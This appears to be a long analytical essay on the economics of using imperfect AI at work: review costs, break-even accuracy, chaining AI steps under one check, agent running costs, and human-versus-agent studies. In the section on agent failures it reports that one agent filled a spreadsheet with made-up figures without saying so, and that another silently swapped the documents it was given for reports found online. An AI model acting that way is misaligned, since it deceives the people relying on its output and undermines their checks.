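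A stricter standard has the opposite effect. The benchmark *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests models on professional workbooks and counts how many attempts pass. As of September 2026, the median pass rate across 20 model configurations was 19.3 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3 percent, two Claude models scored 30.3 and 29.1 percent, and none of the others exceeded 25 percent. If reviewing a workbook takes about the same share of the time needed to do the task as it does in GDPval, only those top three would be worth using. Models can look better than experts in side-by-side comparisons and still produce unreliable spreadsheets.

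### Mistakes that reviewers miss

So far we have assumed that every failed draft is caught and discarded. In practice some get through, and a speed-up that counts only working time leaves out the damage they do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes its title from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

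Lijo shows how much the GDPval result depends on how long it takes to fix a failed draft. With one try, the speed-up is 1.12 times if the expert has to start again and 3.56 times if repairs take no time. The real figure must be in between, and neither figure includes errors that the reviewer misses.

Lijo calculates a break-even point by dividing the time an AI tool saves per task by the number of extra errors per task in the finished work. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and leaves three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool saves time overall only if an error takes less than ten hours on average to fix.

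Lijo applies this to an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave consultants a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5 percent got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and only 60 percent were right. Using the model was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI. In real consulting work, a wrong recommendation surely costs a client more than 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

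Lijo also models how long it makes sense to spend checking, assuming that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time spent. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile when more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the best amount of checking leaves errors in about 0.85 percent of the finished work, however many drafts had errors to begin with.

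Each tenfold reduction in a model's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work is no more accurate until the model is good enough to use unchecked. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, a firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

People who trust the model too much look more productive than they are. In Lijo's example, a person who thinks the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each, but the extra errors leave the firm 33.5 minutes worse off overall. The numbers depend on the exponential assumption, but trusting the model too much makes work faster and less accurate under any assumption about how people search.

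Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. Thirty percent of the drafts contained errors. When the reviewer knew this, it missed none of them. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of drafts contained errors, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures and missed the error in 22.5 percent of briefs. The experiment was small, used one model, and stated the costs of checking and of errors in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about how people behave.

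A firm can also choose to skip review. In Infante's example, a publisher translates books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator charges $18,000 and makes practically no mistakes. Machine translation is almost free, but reviewing it costs $6,000 plus the cost of redoing any wrong sentences. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs $50 in lost business.

The same formula applies to the reviewed translation, with *H* = $18,000 and *R* = $6,000, so it costs less than the human translator once the machine gets about a third of the sentences right. Infante's estimate is slightly higher, at a little over 35 percent. The savings then grow steadily until accuracy reaches about 97.4 percent, above which it is cheaper to publish the translation unchecked. At 99 percent accuracy, 50 wrong sentences cost the publisher $2,500, while review would cost about $6,200. The publisher then no longer needs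 anyone to translate or review, even though the machine is still worse than the human translator.

The $50 cost of a wrong sentence is arbitrary, as Infante admits, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a wrong sentence cost $5, the publisher should skip review as soon as the machine got 28 percent of sentences right. At $500, the machine would need to get about 99.8 percent right. Subhuman AI can therefore replace people completely where mistakes are cheap, even if it makes a lot of them, but where mistakes are expensive, the publisher needs people to check its work until it is almost perfect.

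An average can also hide rare disasters. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts in GDPval, or nearly 2 percent of all its drafts, were catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If each catastrophic draft caused $20,000 in damage, the average damage would be about $366 per task, slightly more than the $361 an expert's time costs. Experts make terrible mistakes too, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure how often, so we can't tell how much of this risk is new.

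### What it costs to run the AI

Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task, so the cost hardly mattered. It matters more for today's agents, which work through long series of steps. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites an estimate that the price of a token has fallen 600-fold, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat does. A firm that moved from chat to agents would therefore spend more per request despite the fall in price, although it would also get much more work done.

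Recent measurements vary enormously between models:

- For long AI research tasks in June and July 2026, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports an average of $89.90 per task for Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 for GPT-5.5 and $3.90 for LongCat-2.0. Opus scored 0.790 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772.
- On one set of physics engineering tasks, *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports $32.98 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $4.59 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with scores of 0.417 and 0.399.
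- For data analysis at October 2026 prices, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports $8.46 per task for Astra and 5.5 cents for GLM, a difference of about 150 times.

Under the GDPval formulas, GPT-5 broke even on cost at 24 percent. If a draft cost $89.90, more than the $86 cost of reviewing it, break-even would be 49 percent. At $3.90 it would be 25 percent. The comparison is too harsh on Opus, because a person would presumably take much longer over a long research task than over the average GDPval task. Still, the most expensive agents can lose much of their cost advantage, while the cheapest lose almost none.

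Firms therefore face the same trade-off when choosing between two AI models as when choosing between AI and people. If an expert would charge $361 to redo a failed task, raising the chance of success by one percentage point saves an average of $3.61. An agent that costs $28 more per task, as Astra does in the physics example, must succeed about eight percentage points more often to be worth the extra money. The two models' scores in that example differ by less than two points. Scores are not success rates, but a firm with tasks like these would probably do better with the cheaper, slightly worse model.

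The direction of costs is less clear. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that we have good data on how quickly the tasks AI agents can do are getting longer, but not on how much those tasks cost to do. The cost matters relative to human labor, so an agent that costs three times as much but replaces three times as many hours is as good a bargain as before. If costs grow faster than the hours replaced, the newest abilities could cost more than most employers would pay.

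Newer models don't always use more computation, though. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and scored a little lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45. Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra's tokens are not cheap, at $10 per million for input and $50 per million for output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On these figures, rising costs are a problem at the frontier but not yet in general, and the reviewer still costs more than most of these agents for a typical GDPval task.

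Firms may also have to spend money before the first run. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied which computer-vision tasks would be worth automating, not just which ones AI could do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by letting firms choose how accurate to make the system. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest option is often a mediocre system that does part of the task and leaves the rest to people.

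Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. If each firm pays for its own system, only about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay, is worth automating, and most of that only partly. If one provider sells the same system to every firm that needs it, the share rises sharply, and firms that buy it typically automate most of the task. Language models are closer to the second case.

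## How can rearranging steps hand AI work it does worse?

In the GDPval calculations, review accounted for nearly all of the break-even point. If a firm lets AI do several steps before a person checks the work, it may pay for one check instead of several. It may then be cheaper to give AI a step that a person does better, because the work doesn't have to stop partway for a check. Demirer and colleagues work out when this happens.

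### One check for several steps

In the model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand in a known time, or augment it by prompting AI and checking the result, which takes *t* minutes per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the person keeps trying until one succeeds, the step takes *t*/*q* minutes on average, not counting the time the AI takes to run.

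A step is automated only if it belongs to a chain, in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last output. An attempt succeeds if AI gets every step right, so a chain of *n* steps takes *t*/(*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ) minutes, where *t* is the time to prompt for and check the last step. Adding a step makes failure more likely but doesn't lengthen each check. For example, the data scientist is assumed to need the same time to check the report whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it.

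Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, which come in the order shown. The units are arbitrary, so call them minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step goes to whoever can do it in less time, a person does the time-consuming step and the hard step, AI does the easy one, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. About three in four attempts fail, but each failure wastes only four minutes.

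People have a large advantage at the hard step, but it goes to AI because it comes between a long step that AI nearly always gets right and a step where a person has to check the work anyway. If a person took over at the hard step, they would first have to spend 25 minutes checking what AI had done so far. AI would not get the hard step without the long step before it. If a person did the long step and AI did the other two, the work would take 39.8 minutes instead of 35.4.

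Demirer and colleagues prove that rearranging steps can give AI any step, however much better people are at it, if the neighboring steps have the right costs. The proof doesn't show how often that is the case.

The example also relies heavily on the final check, which takes four minutes and reveals any mistake in a step that would take 25 minutes to verify directly. This is sometimes realistic. If a program has to reproduce last year's accounts to the cent, one comparison tests every earlier step. But a report based on the wrong data can read just as well as one based on the right data. If the final check took more than about 9 minutes, the chain would be slower than the 35.4-minute arrangement. If the check still took four minutes but never revealed mistakes in the step that is slow to verify, the work would take 14.8 minutes and 5 percent of it would be wrong. The chain would then be worthwhile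 only if a wrong result took less than about 410 minutes to deal with.

### Ten equal steps

A simpler case shows how reliable AI has to be for a single check at the end to save time. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and every check takes one unit of time. Counting retries, checking each step separately takes 10/*p* units on average, and checking only at the end takes 1/*p*¹⁰. The single check takes less time when *p*⁹ is greater than 1/10, or *p* is above about 0.774.

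| Chance AI gets a step right | Ten checks | One check at the end | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 | 1,024 | 20.0 (ten checks) |
| 70% | 14.3 | 35.4 | 9.9 (four checks) |
| 80% | 12.5 | 9.3 | 6.1 (two checks) |
| 90% | 11.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 (one check) |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 (one check) |

The firm can use any number of checks from one to ten. If AI succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, the firm does best with two checks, one halfway and one at the end. When AI's success rate on each step is *p*, a chain of *n* equal steps beats *n* separate checks whenever *np*ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 1. AI therefore needs to succeed more than half the time for a chain of two steps and more than 95.5 percent of the time for a chain of a hundred. If AI fails at least half the time on every step, no chain helps.

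If checking an output takes as long as doing one step by hand, AI can't save time on a single step, because a person could do the step in the time it takes to check it. But AI can still save time on a long chain of steps with one short check at the end. Ten steps take 10 units of time by hand, while a ten-step AI chain with 90 percent reliability per step takes 2.9 on average. I think this is the most important thing the model adds to the argument.

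### When the assumptions fail

The threshold of 0.774 assumes that the final check takes no longer for a long chain and catches every error, that reruns are free, and that failures are independent.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain may take longer to check, and argue that chaining still helps if the extra time is less than the added step would take on its own. That is right, but the reliability AI needs rises quickly with the extra checking time. If each extra step adds a tenth of a unit to the final check, one check is better than ten only when *p* is above 0.83. If it adds half a unit, *p* has to be above 0.94. If the person has to check every step in full, a single check is never better.

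The assumption that reruns are free matters less at current prices. The threshold is again about 0.83 if running a step costs a tenth as much as a check, and about 0.94 if it costs as much as a check. The correction for rerun costs is tiny at GPT-5's cost on GDPval, but not for the most expensive agents.

Missed errors are more serious. At 90 percent reliability per step, a ten-step chain contains a mistake 65 percent of the time. If the person checking the final result misses one faulty result in ten, about 16 percent of the accepted work is wrong. Checking each of the ten steps with the same miss rate would leave about 10 percent wrong and take more than four times as long, so a single final check might still be better. But if that check misses half of the faulty results, 48 percent of the accepted work is wrong.

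People often check AI output lightly. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) reproduces results from an experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for short writing tasks. A third of them said they had submitted its first output unedited. Those who said they had edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and people who spent longer did not get better grades. The tasks didn't require factual precision, so there was less to catch than in an audit, but the result is a reason to doubt that a single human check at the end is enough.

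Failures that are not independent can help or hurt. Suppose AI fails at every step on one job in ten and gets everything right on the others. Each step still succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the whole ten-step chain now also succeeds 90 percent of the time, instead of 35 percent. However, retrying the failed jobs is useless. Without retries, a person would run the AI once, check the result, and do all ten steps by hand if it failed. Counting a check or a step by hand as one unit of time, the independent case would then take 7.5 units, compared with 2.9 with retries. That is still less than the 10 units it takes to do everything by hand, but most of the saving came from retries.

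### Why the order of the steps matters

Two workflows with the same steps can get very different amounts of help from AI. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well (8 minutes by hand, 6 per AI attempt, 70 percent success) and two that it does badly (6 minutes by hand, 3.5 per AI attempt, 30 percent success). If good and bad steps alternate, the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes, because even a good step takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI, and any chain of AI steps would include a bad one. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

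They call a workflow fragmented when the steps AI does well are scattered through it, and propose an index to measure this. The index is the average cost of a plan made by someone who knows in advance which steps AI would get right on the first try. This planner checks each unbroken run of those steps once and does every other step in the cheapest way available. When all checks take equally long and no step is quicker to do by hand than to check, the index lies between a quarter of the lowest achievable cost and one and a quarter times it. Because that range is fivefold, the index can roughly indicate which workflows suit AI but is too imprecise for budgeting.

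Demirer and colleagues assume a fixed set of steps in a fixed order. A firm that could move its AI-friendly steps together would gain, and one that could drop a step altogether, as shoe factories did when they stopped measuring feet, might gain more. Because the model allows neither change, it understates in this respect what reorganization could achieve.

### Why better AI may change little at first

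For the same reason, the benefits of better AI are uneven. Demirer and colleagues take the hard and easy steps from the three-step example and raise AI's quality, α, from 0 to 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹.

- Below α = 0.5, a person does everything, which takes 14 minutes, and improvements in AI make no difference.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step. The total falls slowly, to 10.3 minutes.
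- Above about 0.92, AI does both steps under one check, and the total falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1.

When the firm switches to the chain, AI still gets the hard step wrong 58 percent of the time. Done separately, that step would take 8.4 minutes with AI and 6 by hand. After the switch, a small improvement in AI saves almost thirty times as much as it did just before.

Demirer and colleagues connect this with the slow payoff from steam and electricity. The size of the jump in their example depends heavily on the exponent of 11, which makes success at the hard step rise very steeply near the end. A country has many workflows with different thresholds, so its total gains could rise smoothly even if each firm's gains came in jumps.

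### Hand-offs between people

Jobs have been fixed so far, but in the long run firms can also change which steps each job includes. In the model, a worker's wage equals the total skill the job requires, and the employer pays that wage for the whole time the job takes, so a professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. Splitting up jobs would therefore always save money if it weren't for hand-offs, the time it takes to pass unfinished work to someone else and explain it. Finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more than paying the professor for the minute it takes to wipe the board.

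Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing off the work takes 3 units of time after the first task and half a unit after the second. If hand-offs took no time, using three specialists would be cheapest, at a total cost of 9. With hand-off time included, having one person do the first two tasks and another do the third is slightly cheaper, at 18 against 18.5 for three specialists.

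If AI does the opening task and a person only checks it, the person needs 1 unit of skill instead of 3. With the times unchanged, three specialists cost 10.5 and the combined job costs 11, so the job splits up again. AI made the explaining cheaper because a less skilled person does it. But AI can also make jobs broader, because adding tasks to a job costs less when the job needs less skill. Demirer and colleagues say that the model doesn't predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower.

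### Does the pattern appear in real work?

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions about where people use AI within existing jobs. To do this, they need to know which steps AI could help with, which steps people use it for, and the order of the steps.

Their broader dataset is O*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had already judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. To measure actual AI use, they rely on Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they asked GPT-5-mini to put them in a sensible order. The other dataset, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, covers 525 groups of business processes such as procurement and inventory, with 13,482 steps in the order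 that practitioners recorded. It has no information on AI, so they gave each step the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar description.

AI steps come in runs more than they do in 1,000 random reshufflings of each dataset. But the average run is only 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Any run longer than one step has at least two, so at least 55 percent of the "chains" in O*NET and 84 percent in the business processes are a single step.

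**Is a step more likely to go to AI if its neighbors do?** Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if people also used AI for a task next to it. After they accounted for differences between families of occupations or kinds of activity, the increase fell to between 4 and 6 points. Even that is substantial, because people used AI for only about 13 percent of O*NET tasks. Tasks two positions away made no clear difference. The business-process data had too few comparable steps for this test.

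In the business processes, workflows whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used less AI. Among workflows with the same share of AI-suitable steps, a one standard deviation increase in scatter was associated with a share of AI-executed steps about 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09 and not distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect is easier to see in the business data because the order of steps is recorded there. That is plausible, but the O*NET result could also simply be a failure to replicate.

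Neighboring steps have a lot in common besides their position. They often use the same documents and software, and someone who opens Claude to draft a letter may well use it to edit the letter too. AI may also just be good at both steps, and the raters' yes-or-no judgment of whether AI could help only crudely controls for this. In the business data, neighboring steps also tend to have similar descriptions, so they may have received the same label from the same O*NET task, which alone would create runs. Demirer and colleagues say they found associations, not causal effects.

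The bigger gap for the argument about subhuman AI is that none of the data show whether AI was worse than a person at the steps it did, whether one request covered several steps, or whether people checked the work only at the end. The model's most surprising prediction is that firms give AI steps that people do better, but these tests would come out much the same if AI were taking over only the steps it does best. The usage data are also from early 2025, before agents that work through long series of steps were common, so the short chains are weak evidence of what firms do now.

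### Other ways that steps depend on each other

Demirer and colleagues link steps through a shared check, while Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, links them through what people learn by doing them. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing and the programmer debugs its code as quickly as their own, an eight-hour job takes four hours. If they debug at three-quarters of the speed because they didn't write the code, the job takes five hours and twenty minutes. At half the speed it takes eight hours, so AI saves no time.

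In that case the programmer may keep writing code that AI could write, and automating the first few steps of a workflow adds little or nothing to output. Once AI can also debug, nobody needs to understand the code and all eight hours are freed, so the last steps automated bring most of the gain. This runs counter to the idea that firms will hand AI work it does worse, because here they keep people on work that AI can do well.

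Something similar may happen to the people who do the checking. Autor describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centers that adopted AI to help find precancerous growths. After the AI arrived, the share of examinations in which doctors working without it found such a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study had no comparison group of centers without AI, and the patients may have differed, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, a firm that chains steps together today could have worse checkers in a few years.

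Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that a product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, which has the same feature. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can put more care into the rest. They call this the focus mechanism.

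A simplified example shows how rearranging work can favor a worse machine. Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and the quality of the product is the two multiplied together. A worker who spends half the day on each produces quality of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a free machine does one task at quality *q*, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the product's quality is *q*. The machine improves the product whenever *q* is above 0.25, half the worker's 0.5 on the same task. If the job has ten tasks and the machine takes over one, it needs to be only about 39 percent as good as the worker at that task.

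This works only if a lack of time is what limits quality. A lawyer who already negotiates as well as they ever will won't do it better with a free afternoon. It also doesn't replace the worker, who still works a full day. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise under partial automation, and that adding up exposed tasks overestimates job losses when tasks depend on each other this way. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that whether the remaining tenth of a job becomes a better job or just a smaller one also depends on whether customers want more of the product once it is cheaper or better.

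Chaining also requires that a firm can separate steps from the person who does the rest of the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that where this separation costs little, AI takes over a task and the job shrinks. Where it costs a lot, AI makes the worker better at the job but doesn't remove anyone from it. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists what can hold tasks together: the need to synchronize actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. The last of these is a problem for chaining, because Demirer and colleagues need a final output that someone can check, which is also what makes a job easy to break up.

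In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a machine with a standardized interface, which anybody can hand work to, tends to split the job around it, whereas one that works well only if its operator knows the context tends to broaden that operator's job.

*How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) starts from the opposite kind of machine, one that is narrow but fast. Firms choose how many steps to put in each block of work, how fast to run it, and whether a person or a machine does it. Shorter blocks are easier to do but require more hand-overs. In the semiconductor plants in the study, loading and unloading the machines alone accounted for more than 10 percent of the cost of many production steps.

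They find that automation depends on both volume and block length. At low volumes firms don't automate, because the machine would sit idle. At middle volumes firms automate blocks of middling length, since very short blocks leave a machine idle much of the time and very long ones need too general a machine. At high volumes firms automate all but the longest blocks. They find a similar pattern in Wright's survey of hand and machine work.

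People made up for the old machines' lack of skill by cutting work into smaller pieces, but with language models it may help to join pieces together. This is because a welding robot is expensive to set up for each kind of work but makes welds that are easy to trust, while a language model can attempt almost anything with little setup but needs someone to check its work. The savings with a language model therefore come from checking less often.

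### Which shortfalls can rearrangement hide?

A firm can give AI a step it does badly by grouping it with steps it does well. In the three-step example, AI is assigned the hard step even though it fails at it 70 percent of the time. If a second step just like it is added before the easy one, a single AI chain through all four steps would take 52 minutes, compared with 41.4 minutes if each step goes to whoever does it better. The fastest arrangement takes 22.7 minutes. AI does the time-consuming step and one hard step under a single check, and a person does the other hard step. A chain can include an occasional step that AI does badly, but failures compound, so a few such steps in a row soon use up the time saved.

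Rearrangement can also let people skip checking work in progress, provided that mistakes show up at the end. It helps little when the final product is slow to check. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, describes a "packaging cost" of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, including specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. A long chain spreads this cost over more steps but doesn't eliminate it.

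In GDPval, the model did each task from start to finish unattended and reviewers checked only the finished product, so joining more steps within a task would not shorten their review. To shorten it, a firm would have to review several tasks together, make the product quicker to check, or stop checking it.

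## How do AI agents compare with people on the same work?

The graders in GDPval saw only finished products. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares, step by step, recordings of people and AI agents doing the same computer work. The agents were language models that could operate a computer by clicking, typing and running code.

To choose the tasks, the researchers reviewed the O*NET entries for 287 occupations that rely on computers and identified five recurring skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents working alone. The final 16 tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. Most take place in a simulated software company that other researchers had built for testing agents. A program scores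 each result at a series of checkpoints, so partly completed work can earn partial credit.

Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. Three AI agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, a commercial agent called Manus, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands did each task twice, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4, so there were 64 agent runs in total.

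A list of clicks and key presses says very little about how somebody works, so they turned each recording into an outline:

1. A tool logged every action along with a screenshot. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981.
2. A program compared successive screenshots and split the recording wherever the picture changed sharply, for example when a person switched from a browser to a code editor.
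3. A language model joined neighboring pieces that served the same purpose. Adjusting column widths, bolding a header and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet.
4. The model described the goal of each step, working up from small steps to larger ones until it had an outline of the whole task.
5. The model matched the steps in one worker's outline to those in another's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

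### Same steps, different tools

Human and agent workflows were quite similar in outline. About three-quarters of their steps matched, and about 84 percent did when Wang and colleagues compared only the agents that reached the end of the task with people who used no AI.

People worked in programs like Excel, PowerPoint and Figma, while agents wrote code in 93.8 percent of cases, even for visual work. For the landing page, OpenHands drew an image with Python code when it ran on GPT-4o and wrote a web page in HTML when it ran on Claude.

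This habit caused some of the agents' failures. They usually wrote documents in formats that suit programs, such as Markdown, then converted them to the Word or PowerPoint files people wanted, and the conversion often went wrong. In the engineering tasks, they often got stuck setting up software and starting servers. ChatGPT Agent also had trouble reaching the simulated company's websites, probably because of security settings. A firm could fix some of this without a better model through environmental control, such as accepting another file format or setting up the software in advance.

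### Fast, cheap and often wrong

People earned 84.6 percent of the available credit and the agents 47.3 percent on average.

| Skill | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
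| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |

The best agents came close to people in computation and writing, but the comparison covered only four computation tasks and two writing tasks. Choosing the best of four set-ups after seeing the results also overstates how well the agents did.

Some of the agents' failures would be hard for a reviewer to notice, so a single check at the end of a chain could easily miss them. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up ones in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given and switched to reports it found online. In data analysis, agents made calculation errors in 37.5 percent of cases.

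On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time than people. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2 percent less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4 percent less). Wang and colleagues didn't estimate costs for the two commercial agents.

These costs don't include checking the results. If checking costs 27 percent as much as doing the work, as it did in GDPval, OpenHands has to produce an acceptable result 31 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 37 percent with Claude to break even. It received 34.5 percent of the credit with GPT-4o and 50.3 percent with Claude. Those scores include partial credit, so the share of fully correct results can't have been higher and was probably lower. The saving of more than 90 percent could therefore almost disappear once somebody has to check the work.

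The agents' low scores are also out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from early 2025, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

### Using AI for a step or for everything

The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of the human workflows, although nobody had told them to. In three-quarters of these, they used AI to augment their own work, such as by asking ChatGPT for design ideas. Freelancers who used AI this way were 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, and their workflows changed little.

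Workers who handed the whole process to AI were 17.7 percent slower. Wang and colleagues call this automation, but the workers still had to review and debug what the AI had built, often for longer than the task would have taken by hand. Only 40 percent of their steps matched those of people working without AI, compared with 77 percent for those who used AI for particular steps.

This is very weak evidence that chains are a bad idea. A quarter of 48 workflows is about 12, so the speed-up comes from roughly nine workflows and the slowdown from roughly three. The workers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suspect that less expert workers were more likely to hand over everything, and they would presumably have been slow anyway. The result does illustrate when a chain fails, because workers who handed over everything had to go back through the intermediate steps to find out what had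 gone wrong, and so lost the saving from checking only once.

### Matching a professional on a whole project

Partial credit makes weak agents look more useful than a paying client would find them. The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, gives no partial credit. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

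Three human judges vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and they agree 94.4 percent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best score has risen quickly:

| When | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
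| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Manus was also the best agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where it earned 53 percent of the credit. The tasks were different and the index's projects are much longer, but the gap between 53 and 2.5 percent suggests that the scoring method matters a lot.

Part of the early rise came from better equipment. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents in the first round had one hour and very little of the software the projects needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, if the project needed one, a powerful graphics chip. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after an initial set of these upgrades,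 and in July GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.3 and 8.3 percent with equipment much like Fable 5's. Most of the difference must therefore come from the models or from Fable 5's larger budget.

The latest jump is even harder to explain by equipment. Anthropic gives scores of 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which is about half of Fable 5.2's score. Because each project either passes or fails, a moderate improvement in quality can make many projects pass at once, so the jump may make the improvement look larger than it is.

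The index covers an unusual part of remote work. Scale Labs left out projects that require contact with the client, physical labor or a long wait for results. Judges also have to be able to see or hear the output, so the projects lean heavily toward video, 3D models, music and design. Brand and Burnham mention one project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations, that took the freelancer 60 hours. A lot of office work consists of text and spreadsheets, which suit AI better, so the index probably underestimates what agents can do there.

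Other features make the work easier than it would be on the job. Every brief contains all the necessary information, and the agent never has to ask the client what they meant or work from a company's half-documented procedures. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a near-perfect score would mean people spend more time delegating and checking, and wouldn't show that AI could take over whole jobs.

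The models were no worse at long projects than at short ones, though in a chain where each step adds an independent chance of failure, long projects should fail much more often. Success seems to depend on the kind of work instead. Current models can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a game, tasks that don't take a skilled person long, but they can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes when a person would need hours. This doesn't refute the chain model, because long and short projects also involve different kinds of work, and agents can correct their own mistakes.

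### Splitting the work up

Reorganization could help in two ways here, by dividing the work between a person and an agent or by dividing it among several AIs.

Wang and colleagues had a person help Manus with a data analysis task it had failed because it couldn't find the right files. Retrying would probably not have helped, since the agent failed at the same place for the same reason. When the person found the files and handed them over, Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone. This was a small demonstration, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how one step that AI can't do may hide its ability to do the rest.

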